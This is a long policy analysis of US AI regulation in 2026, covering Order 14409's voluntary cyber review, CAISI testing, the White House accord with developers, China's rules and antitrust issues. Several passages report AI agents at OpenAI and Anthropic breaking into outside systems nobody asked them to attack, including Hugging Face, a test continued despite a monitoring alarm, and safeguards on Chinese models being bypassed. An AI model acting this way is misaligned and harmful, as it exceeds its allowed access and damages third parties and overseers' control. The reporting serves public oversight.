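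Supporters of binding rules also argue that a single disaster could bring much harsher rules than those now proposed. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators stopped issuing operating licences to new reactors for about a year. A comparable halt in AI would shrink the American lead far more than a few weeks of review. The argument works only if the lighter rules make a disaster less likely, and nobody can say how much they would reduce the risk. Opponents can reply that Congress might pass a harsh law anyway, in addition to the lighter one.

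Public distrust of AI may slow the country down even without a disaster. CSIS argued that the high valuations of American AI companies depend on mass adoption, which public opposition threatens. It also argued that the government can hardly win people's trust without a national discussion of regulation. If so, the absence of rules also hurts American competitiveness, although it would limit how widely Americans use AI rather than lower the test scores of the best models.

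### China's own rules

China has imposed binding rules on its AI developers for years. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens state power. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and others with batches of questions, many of them political. An employee at one company said approval had taken months.

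Moonshot went through this process and still built the model that led the open-weight field in December 2026. This is fair evidence that a developer can go through a mandatory review and stay close to the frontier, though Moonshot might have done better without it.

Opponents reply that the Chinese rules have different aims. They protect the Communist Party from criticism, whereas American proposals mostly concern cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Tests of Chinese models support this distinction. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Chinese developers apparently face few of the burdens that an American rule on dangerous capabilities would impose.

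The Chinese government also applies its rules selectively. The 2023 measures exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, and the final text was less strict than the first draft. By the formula above, this kind of review delays release but doesn't restrict development. Americans can fairly cite China as a precedent for a rule of that kind, but not for one that stops training.

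In October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. But the controls would mainly apply to exports, and Chinese companies could keep building stronger models at home. The proposal is therefore better evidence that Beijing treats AI as a strategic asset than that it is willing to slow down.

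### Small companies and open-weight developers

A compliance cost that is minor for a large company can ruin a start-up. If testing, lawyers and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million spends 25%. Large developers can also afford staff who know the officials and the forms. A badly designed rule could therefore protect the biggest companies from rivals that might have kept the country ahead of China.

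Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting companies whose models fall below a set threshold. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of 2024, for example, would have covered at most 15 companies. A small company that builds a very powerful model would still have to comply, but its model can cause as much damage as a large company's.

Open-weight developers of any size can't withdraw a model or close a user's account once the weights are public, so a law requiring them to do so would amount to a ban on open release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open-weight models. Mozilla wrote that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

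China already leads in open-weight models. The best American one in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure and about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on November 20 that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

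An American ban on open weights would leave these companies with Chinese models or closed ones. American safeguards can have a similar effect. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help with the analysis, so it used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The competition argument is strongest here, because a ban would push American users toward a rival's products while attackers could still use those products.

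That still leaves room for a narrower law covering only models more capable than any already available for download. Such a law would not affect a model like Ergo, which a Chinese model had overtaken before Ergo's release. It would apply when an American developer was about to publish the weights of a model that surpassed all those available, which is also when publication would help Chinese developers most. The House chairs instead favoured rules for users. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

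### Whether China would slow down too

The calculation of the lost lead assumes that China keeps developing AI while the United States waits. If both countries accepted similar limits, each could slow down without losing ground to the other. Lifland thinks such an agreement is probably necessary and that the United States should negotiate one, because making very advanced AI safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. Sacks also thinks the lead is short, but concludes that the country should avoid new burdens. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

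The two governments have agreed on a few principles. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December.

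Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. An incident channel could be useful even between rivals, since neither government wants to mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But the public accounts of the talks mention no limit on training or release, and no way for one country to check on the other's laboratories. An American official deciding on a binding rule in December 2026 could not assume that China would match it.

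## How the voluntary review of new models works

Because there is no binding rule, federal officials usually see a new model before its release only if the developer agrees to show it to them. By autumn 2026, there were three voluntary arrangements for checking frontier models or their developers. They cover different risks, and their findings go to different people.

| | CAISSI's testing agreements | Order 14409 | White House accord |
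|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2024, with more companies in May 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who does the checking | CAISSI, with other agencies | Security agencies, with the NSA director deciding | The company's own staff and an outside auditor |
| What they check | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber capability | The company's internal controls |
| Who gets the results | Officials and the developer | Officials, and the developer "as appropriate" | A committee of the company's board |

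### The steps in Order 14409

A single section of Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register, sets out the review in five steps:

1. Agencies build a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work and consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. They had 60 days, until August 1, 2026.
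2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is above the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
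5. The developer and the government may together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The Commerce Department helps design the test, but the order doesn't list the department among the bodies that the NSA director consults about a particular model. If CAISI found a problem while testing the same model under its own agreement, this section of the order would not require the director to ask about it. The law firm Ropes & Gray stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision.

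The order counts the 30 days back from the day the first outside partners get the model, though press reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer plans to give its model to partners on May 31, it could give the government access on May 1, have the partners look for flaws through June and release the model to the public in July. The order doesn't set the length of the partner stage or the date of public release. It limits the government's access to 30 days but sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet its terms.

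Those 30 days don't include the time the NSA director takes to reach a decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the order sets no deadline for the government's answers, which makes it hard for a company to plan a release. The firm also thought developers would have little chance to challenge a decision, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning which of its abilities worried the testers. The order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

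The process can fail at the second step if a developer doesn't ask whether its new model crosses the threshold. Because the threshold is secret, a company can't determine this alone, and even one that wanted to cooperate might misjudge its model. A company that wanted to avoid the review could release its model without asking. The NSA could then test the model as any customer can, but attackers would have access to it at the same time.

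The test covers only cyber capability, so it can miss other dangers in a model even when the developer takes part fully. CAISSI's agreements partly fill this gap for biological and chemical weapons, at companies that have signed one. But a capability test measures what a model can do when asked, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. To find that kind of behaviour, testers would have to watch how a model acts when given a difficult task and an open internet connection.

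If the NSA director decides that a model is covered, the developer may give access and help choose partners, and CISA may help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use the model for defense. But the order doesn't say what should happen if testers conclude, even correctly, that a model is too dangerous to release. Under its last clause, the section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even if officials share such a finding with the developer, the developer can still release the model on the planned date.

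Officials may still persuade the company to wait, or use a power from another law, as the Commerce Department did with its export directive in June. The review would then have supplied evidence for a decision made outside it, under rules the developer could not have found in Order 14409.

### What changed after the May draft

The order that Trump signed on June 2 was "nearly identical" to the draft that Politico had published on May 22, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The main difference was the time allowed for review, which was 90 days in the draft (Your AI Reference, *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review*, 2026) and 30 in the final text, after objections from David Sacks and others.

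Thirty days is probably enough to learn whether a model is a capable attacker, since Mythos Preview found flaws in classified systems within hours. Repairs take longer, and open-source maintainers were slow to fix the flaws Mythos Preview found. Under the 90-day draft, officials could have started reporting flaws to software makers two months earlier than under the 30-day version, but neither version required them to.

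The other reported change is that the final order requires the Commerce Secretary to work "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" (NIST), a phrase missing from the draft, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CAISI is part of NIST, so the added phrase brought the department's technical staff closer to the process, but it didn't give CAISI a vote on which models the order covers.

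### The unpublished framework

The order left the practical details to a framework that the agencies had to write by August 1. A White House official said in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that they finished on time. On August 4 the White House went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones, according to Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

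Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House would show the framework only to participating companies. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Outsiders don't know who can qualify as a trusted partner, or whether allied governments can.

Some companies may have helped shape the text. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent the White House joint comments. Semafor's sources said those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before the August 4 meeting. Both accounts could be right if the final version differed from the draft.

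The companies reportedly asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference. These tests give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. They can give real users an unfinished model, so exempting them would help determine what counts as a release. Outsiders can't check whether the companies got this exemption without access to the framework.

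The order classifies the benchmark for a good reason. As Campus Technology pointed out, attackers could use a detailed test of hacking skill to evaluate and improve their own tools. The order does not require the framework to be either secret or published. The White House could publish how long a decision takes, who may see a model and what officials do after a bad result without helping an attacker.

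Secrecy also gives large companies an advantage, even if officials treat every submission fairly. These companies know what the government will ask for and can prepare while they are still training a model. A small developer that wasn't at the briefing has to decide whether to hand over its most valuable product under terms it may not have seen. Developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

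Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed it to write its own rules for frontier models. Lawmakers would also have to know the terms of the voluntary system to judge whether it is good enough.

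The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

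### Which models the government has seen

Government testing of unreleased models began before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with CAISI in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta was not among the five companies, though it attended the August briefing.

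Testing Risks of AI for National Security, a group of officials from several agencies, evaluates the models under CAISI's supervision. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The agreements cover more dangers than Order 14409 does but, like the order, have no known consequences for a bad result.

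Forlini listed the models that officials had dealt with by the end of July:

- Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the June export directive in effect took off the market. Officials then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before it made them available again.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on which the government worked closely with the company before its debut on July 9.
- Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which the company said on July 21 it had made available to the government before release.

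All of these cases came before the agencies had finished the framework, so they provide little evidence of how well it works. Semafor reported that the framework would probably follow the evaluations already under way. If so, these cases are the best available guide to it, but they differ a great deal. Google described ordinary early access. With Anthropic, the government intervened after release and used a legal order. A company could not have predicted from the text of Order 14409 which treatment it would get.

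GPT-5.6 also shows that even a perfect review of a model's public version before release can miss dangers that arise from how the developer uses its models internally. Within four days of GPT-5.6's debut, agents that OpenAI was testing internally, using a version of it and another model, had broken into Hugging Face.

The public knows very little about the results of the government's tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. The pause continued well after the framework was complete; the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI did release assessments of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in July, so the pause seems to have mostly kept back findings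 about American models, the ones the voluntary system is meant to check.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that Britain's AI Security Institute found but none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies kept confidential, but customers can't judge its work by its results as they can the British institute's.

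### CAISSI's money, staff and leaders

According to Transformer, CAISI regularly receives $10 million a year, and a $10 million government loan spread over two years raised its total for 2026 to about $15 million. That is less than a sixth of the $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview that Anthropic promised to its partners in Project Glasswing.

Transformer reported that the British institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press put the funding ratio at eight to one. The two ratios are roughly consistent once the loan is counted, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million.

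The centre has a small budget, but Transformer described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, is its head of AI safety. Because the team is small, it has to choose between models when several companies release at once, and it can't easily repeat a test each time a developer changes a model. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

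The centre's leadership has been unstable. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired. Transformer reported that the White House had removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

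Even under Fall, CAISI had little influence on the largest decisions. He was reportedly briefed on Mythos's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before the export directive. Yet Transformer concluded that the directive resulted from a struggle among people close to the president and that CAISI's tests had hardly affected it. No company or agency is legally required to act on CAISI's advice.

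In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had prompted the move.

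The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The October report relied on different officials, so the new reporting line seems likely, though its exact form is unclear.

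Critics fear that political staff could soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. CAISSI also never had the legal independence of a body such as the Federal Reserve, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The change matters more because the centre no longer publishes its reports, so if officials rewrote a finding about an American model, outsiders would have no original to compare it with.

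Cairncross also has a part in almost every stage of the arrangement. The NSA director consults him on which models are covered, he helps run the working group on the White House accord, and his office refused to release the framework documents. If CAISSI's officials report to him as well, he will both oversee the testing of models and advise on what to do with the results, roles that are now separate.

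### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 covers companies' internal controls instead of government tests. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

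The single page calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. News accounts describe the layers in slightly different ways, but they appear to be these:

- controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- internal auditors or other oversight staff, with enough authority to stop models from breaking into outside systems
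- an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work
- a committee of the company's board, which reviews the reports of both sets of auditors

These layers address a danger that Order 14409 does not cover. The summer's intrusions began during tests inside companies, and OpenAI's staff let one test continue after a monitoring tool raised an alarm. An auditor with access to the records could ask who received the alarm and why the test continued. Company controls can also operate throughout development, while the government sees a model only near the end.

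The audits' weakness is that the findings stay within the company. Under the reported terms, the auditors' work goes to a board committee, and directors answer to shareholders, who don't bear most of the harm when an agent breaks into someone else's systems.

The terms also leave a lot of room for interpretation. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the requirements for outside assessment as broad. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules that apply to every listed firm. Without comparable rules for AI, two developers with very different safeguards could both tell the public they had passed an audit.

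The White House announced no means of enforcement, though Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Associated Press reported that by November 8 his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, so it is hard to tell how much of their later conduct is due to the accord.

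Microsoft and Amazon, two of the country's largest technology companies, have not signed the accord and so have made no promises under it. This doesn't show that either company refused to sign. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI and took part in the August briefing on the framework. No smaller developer has signed either, including any that might build a frontier model next year.

The signers disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with the first view because it says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but that sentence gives no date or conditions for doing so. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would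 not limit the development of AI or support calls for guardrails.

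## Why voluntary arrangements are defended on security grounds

Some people defend voluntary arrangements only because they dislike regulation, but others argue, for five security reasons, that a voluntary system protects the country better than a law would. Companies often describe their commercial interests in the same terms, and the table separates those interests from the security reasons.

| Argument | Security reason | Commercial reason in the same words |
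|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A published threshold tells adversaries what the government can detect and what it fears | A company doesn't want rivals to learn how its models work |
| Candour | Companies admit more when nobody can use the admission against them | A company wants to avoid fines, lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Speed | Officials can change a test in weeks, while Congress may take years to change a statute | A company wants to sell its product sooner |
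| Cooperation | Agencies need help from the engineers who built the model | A company wants contracts and influence with officials |
| Legal safety | A court can't strike down a duty that doesn't exist, so testing continues | A company wants to keep the option of refusing |

### Secrecy

Order 14409 classifies the test of hacking ability, and the administration has also kept most of the surrounding framework from the public. The White House has not fully explained why, but the case for a secret test is easy to infer. If the government revealed that it worries about models that can take over a certain kind of network, a foreign intelligence service would learn roughly what American defenders can't stop. A developer who knew the threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

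Binding rules can also keep security details secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear power plants to be able to fight off an armed attack. Its public rule describes the attackers in general terms, and the commission shares the details only with people who need them. It also stages mock attacks to test the defenses. Defense contractors work under binding rules on classified information too. Government inspectors check their compliance, and a contractor that fails can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it.

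A voluntary system avoids one difficulty that secrecy creates for binding rules. A court would probably not uphold a fine on a company for crossing a threshold that it had no way of knowing. Officials would have to tell company employees with security clearances what the threshold is, or base the duty on something the company can measure itself, such as the computing power used in training.

Ropes & Gray pointed out another drawback, that classified criteria do not go through the public comment process agencies usually use to set standards. A binding standard could have the same drawback if its criteria were classified, because federal law exempts military functions from the comment requirement.

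### Candour

The early-warning system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force depends on companies reporting candidly, because they usually know more about their own failures than officials do. A company's engineers may know very little in the first days after an incident, and if an early report could lead to a fine, its lawyers will want to wait until the facts are clear. By then the warning may be useless.

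A voluntary report can still hurt the company that makes it if others are allowed to use it against the company. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that someone might later subpoena the data that companies share through Order 14409's clearinghouse for software flaws. The firm pointed to a statute for protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which can shield companies from antitrust and liability claims when they share qualifying information.

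Congress can protect compulsory disclosures in the same way. Banks must open their records to federal examiners, and since 2006 a bank that gives examiners a legally privileged document has kept the privilege against everyone else. In aviation, pilots who report their own unintended violations within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The offer attracts reports because pilots could otherwise be penalized.

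The Super Intelligence Force has threatened companies over late notice, but without a statute it can't promise to keep a prompt report from being used as evidence in a private lawsuit. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Candour also depends on what a company lets its staff say. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied the accusation in an open letter on October 8, and that OpenAI defended the firings the next day.

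OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details.

Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's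 statements about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

These accounts don't settle who is right. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company targeted by foreign spies has good reason to enforce such rules. But the case is a problem for the candour argument even if OpenAI is right about the facts. METR worked at OpenAI's invitation, so OpenAI decided what METR could see and when an employee had told METR too much.

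A law could give an outside evaluator a right to specified information and protect the employees who supply it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to their own managers, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

### Speed

The clearest argument about speed comes from Scott Kupor, who told Curi that a regulatory scheme built on today's knowledge would have "unintended consequences". He is right about the pace of the technology, since Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to the far more dangerous Mythos Preview in about two months. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that one-time certification fails for another reason: no tester can predict what a model will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. It proposed continuous evaluation in real use instead, along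 with duties of care and incident investigations.

Kupor's objection is strong against a statute that specifies the technical test. Congress can avoid that problem by requiring companies to submit to testing and letting an agency choose the test, much as it lets the Food and Drug Administration decide what evidence a new drug needs. The agency could then update the test without another vote in Congress.

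Delegating the rules to an agency would also involve delays, because an agency usually has to invite public comment before it changes a binding rule, which takes months at best. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to say plainly how much authority it was delegating.

The voluntary system has not always been quick either. The White House accord of September 29 had no deadlines, and the companies and the Super Intelligence Force did not agree on any until December 3, about nine weeks later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, four months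 after the accord was signed. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Still, four months is fast when Congress has passed nothing. Commercial supporters of the accord care more about how quickly they can release products. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* described how founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. A law that leaves the details to an agency could let officials change a test quickly, but it could not let founders release products without waiting for any test.

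### Cooperation

Agencies depend on company engineers. Anthropic staff helped intelligence agencies test Mythos on classified systems, and some reportedly worked inside the NSA. A law that makes a company hand over a model can't easily make its engineers point out that the government's test is badly designed. Commerce officials used a related argument in May against letting a spy agency run the tests.

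The companies cooperate partly for commercial reasons. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* noted that early engagement could help a developer build credibility with national security agencies and influence who becomes a trusted partner.

A voluntary process still requires legal work. Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise the confidentiality and intellectual-property terms before agreeing to a review, because those terms were still negotiable. A statute could settle them once for every company, which might leave the engineers on both sides with less paperwork.

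Voluntary arrangements depend on goodwill, which can break down, as it did between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The NSA kept using Anthropic's model during that dispute, but both sides still gained from the arrangement. Cooperation would be harder to maintain if a test result threatened a product launch worth billions of dollars.

Regulators can compel companies and still cooperate with them daily. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, where they are in constant contact with the plant's engineers. But AI models change too quickly for an inspector to learn one over several years, as an inspector can with a reactor.

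### Legal safety

Officials rarely argue openly that voluntary arrangements are safer from legal challenge, though Order 14409 follows this reasoning by disclaiming any power to license models. If the administration had required testing without clear legal authority, a company might have won a court injunction suspending the requirement, and the government could have lost the reviews altogether.

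The risk of a legal challenge is real. On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its case over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. However, that case concerned an executive decision against a single company. A statute imposing the same duty on every developer would remove the most obvious objection, that the government lacks the authority, although companies could still bring free-speech claims. The argument is therefore much stronger for a president acting alone than for Congress.

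### The antitrust suit

Voluntary coordination has legal risks of its own. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

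The complaint traces the coordination to July, when senior employees of several companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves on a slower pace, but not to one company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. But plaintiffs first have to prove that an agreement exists, and the four executives' public support for an essay may show only that they held similar views.

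Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

If a statute made every developer wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, each could comply without making an agreement with its rivals. For measures that slow companies down, avoiding antitrust risk is therefore a reason to have a statute. The White House accord carries less antitrust risk because its signers promised audits and controls but did not agree to limit their pace. Trump's signature does not give them antitrust immunity. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors for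 national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, but only through a formal procedure.

### Whether companies keep their promises

All five arguments assume that companies will do what they promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept an earlier set of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, information sharing and the protection of model weights.

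The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They searched the material each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest until it agreed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50%, and Apple, the last to join, 13%. Five of the six companies behind the 2026 accord were in the study, and their scores averaged 71%. The sixth, xAI, had not made the 2023 commitments.

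Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits the paper's other results. The remaining five companies each earned at most two of three points, so the average can't be above 21%.

The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. The highest score was 92%, for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but it overstates the industry's performance because companies that made no such products often got full marks.

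A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company that protects its weights well may have good reason to say little about how it does so. The scores may also be too generous, since the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct conflicted with it. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done if they had made no promises.

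For every indicator on model-weight security, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have said more. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the companies' promises. It asked for both secrecy and trust, so outsiders could not tell a well-guarded model from a poorly guarded one.

Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, and ways for the public to verify them, such as a report six months after signing. The 2026 accord adds outside auditors, but it sends their findings to a board committee. Some of the December deadlines are also worded as goals. The companies "will aim" to have that committee review compliance by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

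Later evidence is mixed. By June 2026, five companies had agreed to let the government test their models before release, up from two at the end of 2024. But in September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu noted.

### Audits, boards and securities law

Kupor and other officials expect securities law to make the accord enforceable without a regulator. If an auditor tells a board committee in writing that a safeguard has failed, and the company then assures investors that its safeguards work, the company has knowingly made a false statement. Investors who lose money can sue for fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, can bring its own case.

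Directors can also face lawsuits under corporate law if they ignore a central danger. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety, and the two sides settled for $237.5 million in 2021.

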